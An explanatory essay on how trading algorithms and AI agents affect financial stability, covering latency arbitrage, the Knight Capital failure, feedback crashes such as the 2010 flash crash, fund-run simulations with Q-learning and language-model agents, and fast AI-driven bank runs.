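Fast traders also impose a cost every day, not just during crashes. The standard example uses two products that track the S&P 500. One is a future, a contract traded in Chicago whose value depends on the index at a later date. The other is a fund that trades like a share. Over an hour, their prices move together almost perfectly, but over a millisecond the correlation disappears because one price moves first and the other takes a moment to follow. A program that detects a rise in the future's price can sell the future and buy the fund before the fund's price catches up.

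A small lead is therefore valuable. In 2010, a company called Spread Networks invested $300 million in a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round-trip time for data from 16 milliseconds to 13 (Budish, 2023, *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*). Microwave links soon made the cable obsolete by cutting the time to 8.5 milliseconds, according to *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* by the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim.

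According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank, Budish, Cramton and Shim found that the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but remained just as profitable. Textbook economics predicts that competition will remove an easy profit like this. Even in 2005 the opportunity ended long before a person could have noticed it, so the later increase in speed moved it from slower machines to faster ones.

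This happens because exchanges process messages one at a time. Suppose ten firms with equally fast equipment trade the fund, and one of them has an offer in the book when the future's price jumps. That firm tries to cancel its offer while the other nine try to buy at the old price, a practice called sniping. All ten learned of the jump at the same moment, so each is equally likely to have its message processed first, and the firm with the offer loses nine times out of ten.

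Market makers cover these losses by charging a wider spread. In the economists' model, the spread *s* settles where the money that investors pay equals the money that snipers can win:

(investors arriving per minute) × s/2 = (jumps per minute) × Pr(J > s/2) × (average of J − s/2 when J > s/2)

Here *J* is the size of a jump in the asset's value. A jump smaller than half the spread isn't worth sniping. Suppose five investors arrive each minute and the value jumps by 6 cents once a minute. Half the spread is then 1 cent, because at that level the five investors pay 5 cents in total, which equals a sniper's gain from the jump (6 cents minus the 1 cent the sniper pays).

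In the equation, the spread does not depend on latency. If every firm became ten times faster, the jumps would be as large and as frequent as before, and one firm would still be first. Faster trading shortens how long each opportunity lasts, but each new jump creates another. Firms compete by spending on speed, and in the model investors pay for all of it. The equation also connects the race to instability. If the jumps come twice a minute instead of once, the spread rises from 2 cents to about 3.4 cents, so liquidity becomes more expensive just when a market needs it.

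The model assumes that jumps are public news and that firms can trade out of their positions at no cost, so the size of the effect in real markets has to be measured from data. Ordinary order-book records include the trader who got the shares but not those who tried a few microseconds too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. The data contain 2.2 billion messages about the shares of 350 large British companies, from 43 trading days in 2015. The paper counts a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price, at almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

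Shares in the 100 largest companies each averaged 537 races a day, about one a minute. Most often the winner beat the first loser by only 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers changed the order. Races made up about 22 percent of all trading in these shares by value. Six firms won 82 percent of the races, mostly by taking liquidity from everyone else.

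The average race was worth about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later. Spread over all trading outside the races, the cost was 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or £5.30 on a £100,000 trade. Traders paid an average spread of just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues calculated that ending the races would make liquidity 17 percent cheaper. One way to end them is to use frequent batch auctions, which clear orders together instead of one by one.

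"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates that latency arbitrage is worth about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion across the world's stock markets. An earlier estimate for arbitrage between the S&P 500 future and fund alone was about $75 million a year. The global figure is the least certain, because it extends nine weeks of data from one exchange to markets with different rules and different numbers of competing exchanges. Under the paper's alternative assumptions, it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. Widespread latency arbitrage is clearly real, although a high-frequency trading lobbyist had called it a myth. The cost per trade is too small to matter much to a household saving for retirement, but for large investors it offsets part of the savings that algorithmic trading brought them.

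### A test for "qualitatively new"

We can test whether trading agents produce a new effect by comparing markets that differ only in the property thought to cause it, such as speed, similarity or learning. The effect is qualitatively new if removing the property changes the kind of outcome, so that the effect disappears, prices follow a different pattern, or a safeguard that had failed now works. If the same thing still happens, only later or less often, the agents have accelerated an old problem, which may still be serious but doesn't need a new explanation.

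The effect of speed is the difference between the actual market and one in which every program's delay is 100,000 times longer, so that a response takes a second instead of 10 microseconds, while people act at their normal pace. Replaying the programs' trades slowly wouldn't show what would happen in the slower market, because people would have time to step in. *A new sociology of humans and machines* makes the general point that nobody can deduce the outcome of a system that mixes people and machines from either alone.

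Latency races fail this test. If every firm were equally slower, one would still be first, and the exchange would still process its order before the others. The way exchanges process orders creates the race, and speed only determines who wins. A large sell order in a thin order book also fails, because the price drops just as far however long the seller took to decide. The crowding Johnson describes would pass only if fast programs share a few simple rules because they have no time for better ones, and nobody has shown this.

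Speed would have deepened a crash if programs reacted to one another's sales through hundreds of rounds before any person could buy, and if buyers in a slower market would have stopped the fall partway. Showing this requires data on who sold, in what order and in response to what, which price records alone don't provide.

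## Crashes produced by algorithms reacting to one another

A feedback crash is a collapse in prices caused by trading programs reacting to one another, even though each works as its designers intended. One program sells, the price falls, the fall prompts another program to sell, and so on. A firm could therefore check all of its own code afterwards and find nothing to repair.

Knight Capital, which Kumar uses to illustrate what can go wrong with automated trading, was a different kind of disaster. Its program was broken.

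### The faulty program at Knight Capital

Knight was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange opened a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new code to take part. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers that needed it. The eighth still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg, so orders reaching the eighth server activated Power Peg.

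Power Peg sent out a customer's order in small pieces. It originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system without retesting Power Peg. The eighth server therefore kept trading after an order was complete. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own. Kumar put the loss at $440 million, which is roughly $163,000 a second. The SEC put the final loss at more than $460 million.

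The trades also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. So one faulty program can cause large price moves even if no other program reacts to it.

Knight could have prevented most of the loss on its own, without superhuman reflexes, by having a second technician check the servers, testing the old code or using a limit that blocked orders automatically. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff could see a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the system that sent the orders. The account also held positions from other sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

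### The amplification factor

How far prices fall in a feedback crash depends on the amplification factor, which is the further price move that traders' reactions cause divided by the move they reacted to. The model below is an illustration, not an estimate for any real market.

Suppose bad news lowers a price by 1 percent and the amplification factor is 0.5. Traders react to the fall by selling, which lowers the price by another 0.5 percent. Their reactions to that fall take off another 0.25 percent, and so on. As long as the factor is below 1, the total approaches a limit:

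total move = initial move / (1 − amplification factor)

The 1 percent shock ends as a 2 percent fall with a factor of 0.5 and a 10 percent fall with a factor of 0.9. Above 1, the fall has no limit because each round is bigger than the last. With a factor of 1.2, the reactions lower the price by 1.2 percent of its starting value, then 1.44, then 1.73, and after nine rounds the price is down 26 percent. The fall continues until liquidity runs out or trading halts.

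Faster reactions only shorten the fall when the factor is below 1, but when it is above 1 they can leave no time for a person to halt trading. Suppose each round of reactions takes a minute in one market and 10 milliseconds in another. With a factor of 0.9, the price is down 9 percent after 21 minutes in the slow market and after about a fifth of a second in the fast one, but both falls end at 10 percent. With a factor of 1.2, the slow market is down 5.4 percent after three minutes, and a person still has time to halt trading. The fast market is down 26 percent in less than a tenth of a second.

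In real markets the factor varies, because it is the product of how much traders sell after a given fall and how far those sales move the price. If a 1 percent fall leads programs to sell 1,000 contracts, and those sales lower the price by another 0.5 percent, the factor is 0.5. If market makers then cancel half of their buy orders, the same sales lower the price by about 1 percent and the factor rises to about 1, even though the programs' selling rules haven't changed. Fast selling can also raise the factor if the traders who would buy after a fall arrive too late to offset it.

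### 6 May 2010, step by step

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is the best-documented candidate for a feedback crash. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, investigated it together. Share indices had already fallen more than 4 percent that afternoon amid bad news from Europe. They then fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly.

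According to the regulators' account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a fund manager started selling 75,000 E-minis at 2:32 p.m. to protect against further falls in the shares it owned. E-minis are Chicago futures on the S&P 500, and the whole order was worth about $4.1 billion. Reuters identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*.

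The fund manager used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program therefore sells less when the market is quiet, but volume can be high even when few investors want to buy. Suppose fast traders buy 1,800 contracts from the program and pass them among themselves five times. That adds 9,000 contracts to the volume, so the program sells another 810, even though no new investor has bought any.

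At first, high-frequency traders, other intermediaries and long-term investors bought the contracts. Arbitrageurs also bought them while selling shares or the fund that tracks the S&P 500, which spread the selling from Chicago to the stock market. High-frequency traders rarely hold anything for long, and they soon resold the contracts, often to one another. Investigators called this reselling the "hot potato" effect.

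The fast traders could pass the contracts to one another but couldn't absorb them. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts and long-term buyers bought about 50,000. During the same minutes earlier that week, long-term investors had typically sold a thirteenth as much and bought a tenth as much. Other traders had to take the remaining 30,000 contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the intermediaries' combined holdings did not exceed 6,000 contracts on any of the four days they studied.

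The E-mini fell about 3 percent between 2:41 and 2:44, and by 2:45:28 its order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the morning's depth. The fund manager's program had been selling an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute, so it could have used up the remaining buy orders in less than half a minute.

At that moment an automatic safeguard paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had designed it for stop orders, which become orders to sell when the price falls to a set level and can trigger one another. During the pause, traders could place, change and cancel orders but not trade. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then began to rise.

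Individual shares were still falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Many of the orders came from small investors, including stop orders triggered by the earlier fall. Some shares sold for a penny or so because the only bids left were placeholders that market makers had never expected to fill. By 3:08 most prices were back near their earlier levels.

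The timing of the fund manager's sales is the best evidence that other traders' reactions mattered more than the order itself. Its program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next six minutes, more than twice as fast, yet the price rose. The order's size can't explain both the crash and the recovery, so other traders must have responded differently after the pause. The pause may have broken the chain of reactions, or the price may have fallen far enough to attract buyers. Because the two happened at the same time, it is hard to tell which changed the traders' response.

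### Rival accounts

CME Group, which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, objected to the focus on one seller. CME Group (2010) pointed out that the order made up only 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. Share of volume understates the order's size, though, because a contract that changes hands ten times counts ten times. The program's 35,000 contracts were about 44 percent of long-term sellers' net sales before the pause.

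CME Group added that its automatic controls had "operated as designed". This may well be true, although an exchange has an interest in saying so. It is also consistent with a feedback crash, in which every part of the system can work as designed.

The finding most often cited in defence of high-frequency traders is that their trading pattern stayed the same during the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues, who reported it, had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the account that made it. They classified accounts that traded without building up large positions as intermediaries, and the most active of these as high-frequency traders. They then compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in the price, second by second. High-frequency traders tended to buy in the same seconds that the price rose, both during the crash and on the three days before. Ordinary market makers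 tended to sell in those seconds, but their pattern changed during the crash.

In slides on the study, also titled *The Flash Crash*, the researchers concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause" the crash. This contradicted a common belief at the time. In a survey that June, more than 80 percent of American retail advisers had named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the day's volatility.

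The finding is good evidence that fast traders did not panic or attack the market. It is much weaker evidence that their trading did no harm, because a rule that works well on an ordinary day can deepen a fall when an unusually large seller arrives. The data also cover completed trades but not cancelled orders, so they can't show who withdrew liquidity. The regulators based part of their account on an early version of the same analysis, so their account is not independent confirmation of the finding.

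Nanex, the data firm whose definition of an ultrafast event Johnson adopted, disputed that the fund manager had pushed the price down, arguing that the program only placed offers in the book and waited for buyers. But Menkveld and Yueshen, whom Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half the program's orders were market orders. They also argued that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and the exchange-traded fund may have broken down. If so, buyers in one market could no longer support prices in the other.

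A possible new cause of the crash emerged in 2015, when US authorities brought a case against Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, for spoofing the E-mini. Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, in order to mislead others about supply or demand. CME Group (2015) responded that it had concluded "along with regulators" that the futures market did not cause the crash. This is hard to reconcile with the regulators' account, which starts with an order in that market. The prosecution ended in a conviction, but investigators never established whether Sarao had caused the crash or only worsened conditions, according to a popular account, News Anyway's *When Algorithms Collide* (2026).

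Sarao's guilt wouldn't rule out feedback between algorithms. Fake sell orders lower a price only if other traders respond to them, so he may also have helped start the fall.

A more serious rival explanation is that market makers lack the capacity to handle a sudden rush of sales. In a theoretical model by Huang and Wang, they keep too little capacity because it is costly to be in the market all the time. A large enough sell order then finds buyers only after a steep fall, and the price recovers later. This could happen without feedback, even if people traded by hand. In the crash of 2010, prices recovered quickly while the selling continued, which is a reason to think that reactions deepened the fall, but none of these studies measured the amplification factor or showed that a slower market would have stopped the fall partway.

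### 15 October 2014 in US Treasuries

The US government bond market is the deepest of its kind in the world, so a sudden price swing there is more surprising than one in a small company's shares. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year bond fell by 16 basis points and rebounded. A bond's yield is the annual return it offers at its current price, and it falls when the price rises, so this was a price spike rather than a crash.

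*The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a report by staff of the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC, used data on who traded and found no single cause for the twelve-minute swing. The only notable news, slightly weak figures for retail sales, had come out an hour earlier. Some large trades preceded the spike, but they were no larger than on other days, and the data didn't suggest that any one order directly caused the swing. Traders' overall positions changed only modestly during the twelve minutes.

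The staff did find that the order book had become much thinner in the hour before. Principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, often at high speed, kept their spreads narrow but offered to trade smaller amounts. Banks widened their spreads and for a time offered almost no bonds for sale. So many cancellations reached the futures exchange that its computers took longer to process orders. The trading firms supplied liquidity throughout, but they also made the largest share of the trades that used it up.

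Each of these responses makes sense for a firm that doesn't know why prices are moving. Together they left fewer orders to absorb the next trade, which raises the amplification factor. But this explanation rests partly on ruling out other causes. The staff called their findings preliminary and couldn't say whether the cancellations had contributed to the swing, and nobody has reconstructed these events in as much detail as those of 2010.

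### The falls of 2026

Recent falls have destroyed more value than the flash crash, but more slowly. On the Thursday after the US midterm elections in November 2026, the Nasdaq 100 index of mostly technology companies lost 6.4 percent, or a record $2.3 trillion. Finance.ua's *Самый плохой день с 2020 года*, which relays a Bloomberg report in Russian, attributes this partly to fears that the new Democratic majority in Congress would regulate AI more strictly. Automatic options-related trades may have added to the swings. For example, a bank that has sold clients insurance against a fall may have to limit its own losses by selling shares as the price drops. A fixed formula can do this without any learning.

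The selling spread to Asia, where South Korea's market halted automatically. Its main index closed down 6 percent, according to Protos' *Nasdaq suffers record $2.3 trillion loss as AI sell-off deepens*. The Nasdaq 100 regained only about 1.5 percent the next morning. This was not a flash crash, because people had hours to react and prices didn't recover quickly.

Chinese technology shares swung even more violently in July. An index of these shares rose 8.4 percent on 9 July, and four days later 187 Chinese shares fell by the maximum the exchanges allow in a day. Many investors blamed quantitative funds, which choose their trades with statistical models. 虎嗅网's *跌停潮之后* (2026), an analysis in Chinese, concluded that these funds had amplified the fall but not caused it, squeezing several weeks of adjustment into a few days. Technology shares in South Korea and the United States fell in the same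 period, which supports the conclusion that the funds did not cause the fall. The conclusion that they amplified it relies on an argument about how the funds manage risk, not on records of who sold.

In October, the head of India's National Stock Exchange, Ashishkumar Chauhan, blamed algorithms for turmoil in the auction that sets closing prices. He thought traders should retrain the algorithms instead of asking the regulator to change the auction (Lai, 2026, *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil*). "Retrain" could mean changing a fixed rule, so the word doesn't show that any of these programs learned. Like CME Group in 2010, Chauhan had an interest in showing that his exchange's design was not at fault.

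Learning agents are not known to have played a part in any of these episodes. This is only moderate evidence that they played none, because neither prices nor news reports identify the programs behind the trades. But it is consistent with what traders say about their own firms. St. Clair (2026) found in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders expected fear of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep people in the job for a while.

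AI trading agents are easier to find outside the big firms. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded describes using an AI coding tool to build a system that bets on prediction markets around the clock without supervision. The article also cites an estimate that AI agents operate more than 30 percent of the accounts on Polymarket. Prediction markets are tiny compared with the Nasdaq, so a feedback crash among these agents would do little damage to the financial system, but it might be the first such crash that researchers could study.

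### What testing each program alone can miss

Knight could have found its fault by testing its own software. A feedback crash is harder to catch this way because systemic risks can build up even if no algorithm malfunctions and nobody misuses one, as Svetlova (2022) points out in *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*.

Firms commonly test a trading program on past prices and volumes, which can't respond to what the program does. If the fund manager of 2010 had tested its algorithm on an ordinary day's data, the volume in each minute would have been fixed, and selling 9 percent of it would have looked harmless. On 6 May, the volume included trades that others made in reaction to the algorithm's sales.

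Even a test that measures a program's effect on prices can miss the risk of a crash. Suppose that ten firms each have a program whose sales after a 1 percent fall lower the price by a further 0.12 percent. Each program on its own turns a 1 percent fall into one of about 1.14 percent, and a careful firm might reasonably approve it. But the ten programs have a combined amplification factor of 1.2, so a small fall grows until something stops it. The factor would still be 1.08 if one firm withdrew its program, so no firm could have prevented the crash by itself, and none would find a fault in its code.

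People can also be part of the loop. Svetlova describes a World Economic Forum scenario in which human traders stop buying because they no longer understand the market. Trading programs treat the lack of buyers as bad news and sell at lower prices, which gives people even less reason to buy. A test that includes only machines would not capture this interaction.

A better test would run the program in a simulated market with other traders that respond to it, as Wellman's group did. But a firm could not tell whether its program would push the factor above 1 without knowing how the other nine programs behave, which their owners keep secret.

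## Similar agents, simultaneous selling and bank runs

In a feedback crash, one program's sale prompts the next. Similar trading agents can also sell at the same moment without reacting to one another, much as drivers using the same map app take the same detour. The price may fall as far in either case, but a remedy for one cause may not work for the other.

### Why agents that never interact sell together

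Agents may share a model or the data behind it. Suppose 100 funds each sell on one day in ten. If they decide independently, about ten sell on a typical day, and more than 20 sell on fewer than one day in a thousand. If they all rent the same model and give it the same data, all 100 sell on the same days. A supervisor who examined only one fund would see it sell on one day in ten in either case.

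Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada use the term "risk monoculture" for a shared view of risk that leads different institutions to the same decisions. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), they expect it to develop without anyone planning it. Firms converge on the kind of model that works best, a few vendors such as Bloomberg and S&P Global sell the same data to many of them, and mid-sized firms that can't afford to build their own AI have to buy it from a small number of suppliers. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised a similar worry in November 2026 about traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

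Public news can make agents sell at the same time even if they have nothing in common. If a drug company's main product fails its trial, programs with different designs will all value the company's shares less. The price ought to fall, and more varied models wouldn't prevent it.

With strategic complementarity, each participant gains more from an action when more of the others take it. For example, a depositor may believe her bank is sound and still withdraw her savings, because she expects others to withdraw theirs and doesn't want to be last in the queue. Such withdrawals can happen without a shared model or any news about the bank.

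A researcher can identify the cause of simultaneous selling by changing one thing at a time. If the sales spread out over time when the agents use different models, the shared model was responsible. If the agents still sell together, the researcher can remove the complementarity by changing the payoffs so that nobody loses when others leave. Outside the laboratory, the causes often occur together. A shared model may misread a piece of news, and traders with better models then have a reason to sell too, because they expect the price to drop.

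### A redemption game in numbers

*Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, illustrates complementarity with a game adapted from an older model of mutual funds. Fifty investors each hold a $100 share in a fund. Twenty are passive and never leave. Each of the other 30 must decide whether to redeem the share now for $100 or stay until the fund's investments mature. The investments are hard to sell quickly, so the fund has to sell $125 worth of them to raise $100, and the investors who stay bear that cost.

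A number θ between 0 and 1 measures the strength of the fund's investments. If *W* investors redeem, each one who stays receives:

$100 × 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

The fraction at the end is the part of each remaining share that survives the early sales. For a weak, a middling and a strong fund, the formula gives these payoffs for staying:

| Other investors who redeem | Weak fund (θ = 0.45) | Middling fund (θ = 0.60) | Strong fund (θ = 0.80) |
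|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90 | $120 | $160 |
| 10 | $84 | $112.50 | $150 |
| 20 | $75 | $100 | $133 |
| 29 | $59 | $79 | $105 |

Redeeming always pays $100, so investors should leave the weak fund and stay in the strong one regardless of what others do. When many investors leave a weak fund at once, they are only reacting to the same bad news.

In the middling fund, an investor's best choice depends on what the others do. Leaving is better only if more than 20 of the other 29 leave. If all 30 stay, each gets $120. If all 30 leave, each gets $100, and anyone who stayed alone would get only $79. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no investor can gain by switching alone. But the run leaves everyone worse off. The 30 who leave each get $20 less than if all had stayed, and the 20 passive investors each get $75 instead of $120.

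The game has these two equilibria whenever θ is between 0.5 and a little under 0.77. If the fund could sell its investments at no cost, this range would not exist, because staying in the middling fund would pay $120 no matter how many people left. A fund could get much the same result by charging the people who leave for the cost of the early sales.

### Programs that learned to run

Anand and colleagues, economists at Germany's central bank, Stanford, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the University of Naples, then replaced the 30 active investors with AI agents, which in one version were Q-learners. Every round, each agent observed the strength of the fund, chose to redeem or stay, received its payoff and revised one entry in its table of estimated payoffs, with a learning rate of 0.1. The rounds were independent, so the revision didn't include an estimate of future rewards.

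The researchers ran the training 25 times, for 500,000 rounds each time. At first the programs chose almost entirely at random. The probability of a random choice then shrank by a thousandth of a percent per round, to less than 1 percent by the end. Each program made roughly 100,000 random choices per run.

When the fund's strength, θ, exactly determined its return, the Q-learners behaved rather well. They all redeemed if θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed if it was above. At that threshold, staying becomes the better choice for an investor who expects each of the others to be equally likely to redeem or stay. In theory, a run was possible anywhere up to about 0.77, so the Q-learners ran on the fund in only about the lowest fifth of the dangerous range.

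The researchers then added the risk of default. A strength of 0.8 now meant an 80 percent chance that the fund paid the full return and a 20 percent chance that it paid nothing. The average payoff was the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should have behaved the same way. The Q-learners instead learned to redeem together even when the fund was strong. By the end of training, they stayed only when the fund's strength exceeded around 0.85, well above the level at which staying is better even if everyone else redeems.

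The update rule explains why. For a fund with a strength of 0.8, counting a $100 share as 1, the correct entry for "stay" is 1.6 if everybody stays, and the entry for "redeem" is 1. After a default the reward is 0, so the entry for staying falls to 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44. Five defaults in a row bring it down to 0.94, below the entry for redeeming, so the program switches to redeeming. The chance of this on any five tries is about 1 in 3,000, but training is long enough for such rare streaks to occur. The program then receives 1 each time it redeems and learns about staying only from its random choices, which are becoming rarer. Each program that leaves also reduces the payoff of those that stay, so fewer defaults are enough to make them redeem too.

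Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Several variations support the explanation. When investors still received three quarters of the share's value in a default, with the average payoff unchanged, the programs switched to staying at a strength about 0.2 lower and the most wasteful redemptions disappeared. Slower learning delayed the runs. The problem worsened when all 50 investors could leave and the fund could run out of money, with the programs redeeming up to a strength of about 0.95.

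The result depends on the Q-learner getting no data on what staying would have paid once it had redeemed. A real investor can usually look up how a fund did after leaving it. A firm that always gave its program the fund's results, even after the program had redeemed, would remove much of the error. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that constant experimentation would also help but argue that it costs too much to be realistic. Their experiment is better evidence of a flaw that a careless firm could build into its software than of how AI investors in general will behave. The flaw would be easy to overlook because a program that leaves too early never loses money and only gains less than it could have.

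*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), published in the ECB's research bulletin in May 2026, summarises a simulation study that the bank had already published as a working paper in 2025, so the two count as one piece of evidence. The bulletin reports that all the Q-learners redeemed even when fundamentals were strong, which is true of the version of the simulation with default risk.

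### Language models in the same game

In the other version of the experiment, every investor was a separate copy of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each copy read the same description of the game, including the payoff formula, and answered "redeem" or "stay" once. The researchers set the model's randomness to zero and ran three rounds.

The language models all left weak funds and all stayed in strong ones. Default risk made almost no difference, because the models calculated the average payoff instead of learning from a string of results. Anand and colleagues found that the models split when funds were in the middle range. At a strength of 0.55, staying pays only if no more than 13 others leave. The models generally calculated this number correctly but differed in their predictions of what the others would do. Some predicted that everyone would choose the outcome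 best for all, and stayed. Others predicted that everyone would play safe, gave leaving and staying equal odds, or prepared for the worst case, and left.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the monoculture argument. Thirty copies of one model, with identical instructions, did not all make the same choice. Tiny numerical differences in how the computers ran each copy were enough to change its reasoning. A shared model therefore doesn't guarantee simultaneous selling when the right choice depends on guessing what others will do. A shared model is more worrying when the calculation has a clear answer, because all 30 copies agreed in that case. If the shared data had wrongly made a sound fund look weak, they would presumably all have left it.

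When each copy was instead given a slightly different private estimate of the fund's strength, every copy reasoned that the others would leave if their estimates fell below some threshold, and adopted the same rule for itself. At a strength of 0.55, with estimates that could be wrong by up to 0.05, 14 copies stayed and 16 left. They all reasoned the same way, so this time the split came from the differences in their estimates.

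Anand and colleagues suggest private information as a remedy for the models' unpredictability, but it is only a partial one. When the estimates were accurate to within 0.01, the models switched from staying to leaving over a very narrow range around the threshold. A supervisor could predict their behaviour better, but a small deterioration in the fund could make nearly all of them leave at once.

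Sophia Kazinnik, one of the four economists, called language models the safer choice for stability and Q-learners the more predictable one in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025). The comparison isn't quite fair to the Q-learners, because they had to discover the rules by losing money, while the language models received them in writing. Real funds don't give their investors a payoff formula. More of the language-model agents stayed when the researchers removed all mention of funds and shares and called the choices "Action A" and "Action B". The study tested one language model, which newer ones have since replaced, and never put the two kinds of agent in the same fund. A real market would contain such mixtures, which Kazinnik named as a subject for future work.

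### Danielsson and Uthemann's model of a crisis

None of Anand's agents could leave before the others. Danielsson and Uthemann added this possibility in a mathematical model that has no simulated agents.

In the model, every investor either runs or stays. The financial system has a resilience between 0 and 1, and a crisis occurs if the share of investors who run exceeds it. An investor who runs neither gains nor loses money. An investor who stays pays *c*, for example the interest on a loan, and earns *b* if there is no crisis. With *b* at $10 and *c* at $5, staying gains the investor $5 if there is no crisis and loses $5 if there is one.

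An investor on the borderline considers it equally likely that any share of the others, from none to all, will run. If resilience is 0.4, she puts the chance of avoiding a crisis at 40 percent. Staying is then worth 0.4 × $10 − $5, an average loss of $1, so she runs. She breaks even when resilience equals *c/b*, which is 0.5 here. This is the threshold below which the system has a crisis.

AI can change the outcome in three ways, according to Danielsson and Uthemann. First, it may give investors more accurate information. The threshold stays the same, but fewer investors run when the system is sound and more run when it isn't. Anand's language models behaved similarly when they had accurate estimates.

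AI may also lead investors to rely more on shared information. If everyone watches the same signal and knows that the others do too, the signal can coordinate their actions. Calm and panic may then both be possible at the same level of resilience, as they were in the middling fund.

Finally, AI agents can get out faster. The model represents this by assuming that an AI investor who tries to run always succeeds, while a person succeeds only with probability *p*. If μ is the share of investors that are AI agents, the threshold becomes:

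threshold = (c/b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ]

Suppose *p* is 0.6 and *c/b* is still 0.5. With only people in the market, the threshold is 0.30. It rises to 0.40 when half the investors are AI agents and to 0.50 when all of them are. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would be safe with only people in the market but would have a crisis if half the investors were AI agents, even though nobody's information or preferences had changed.

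A phone app that let people withdraw money instantly would also raise *p* and have the same effect, because the formula doesn't depend on intelligence. In a market made up entirely of AI agents, the threshold is the original *c/b*. The agents therefore remove the protection that people's slowness had provided, but add no danger that was not already in the basic model.

The economists go beyond the equations to discuss three weaknesses that they see behind every financial crisis: heavy borrowing, a rush for cash under stress, and the difficulty of seeing who is exposed to what.

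A lender's AI may underestimate the risk of some positions and set margins, the collateral a borrower must put up, too low. Investors then borrow more for exactly those positions. When a shock comes, institutions try to survive rather than maximise profit, so they hoard cash and sell risky assets. The first to sell gets the best price, so each has a reason to sell before the others, and AI lets it do so. The decision is harder because each crisis differs from earlier ones in its details, and because central banks tend to keep their intentions vague, so past data can't show how they will respond next time. Firms that trust an AI because it did well on routine decisions may then depend on it in a crisis, when it is least reliable.

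The same agents can steady the system when a shock is small. An AI that correctly judges a fall to be manageable will hold its position or buy what others are selling in a panic. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to make ordinary days calmer and crises worse. This makes their theory hard to check, because ten quiet years would fit both it and the view that AI has made finance safer equally well.

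Their prediction about speed has less support than their other claims. They write that what once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours, but each investor in their model decides only once, and the model doesn't include the passage of time. They base the timescale on what they know about how fast AI can trade and on events such as the flash crash of 2010. It is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured it.

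### Deposits that move themselves

Banks lend for years at a time but promise depositors their money back on demand. This works because few customers want it on the same day, partly since moving an account takes effort and most people don't check their bank's health or compare interest rates every day.

Until now a bank customer has had to order each transfer. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), a report in Spanish, covers a speech Barr gave in Milan on 16 November 2026, in which he spoke for himself and not for the Federal Reserve. He said that an AI agent with access to the account could notice a better rate elsewhere, or a sign of trouble, and move the money at once. If many customers had similar agents, he said, a run could develop within minutes, faster than banks manage their cash or regulators can step in.

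Fast withdrawals can bring down a bank that could have paid out the same amount over a longer period, even if its loans and bonds keep their value. Suppose a bank has $15 billion in cash and can raise another $5 billion an hour by borrowing against its bonds. If customers withdraw $30 billion evenly over an eight-hour day, the bank can pay them all, because it will have had $55 billion available by the evening. But if they all ask for their money within ten minutes, the bank will have less than $16 billion and will have to refuse nearly half of the withdrawals.

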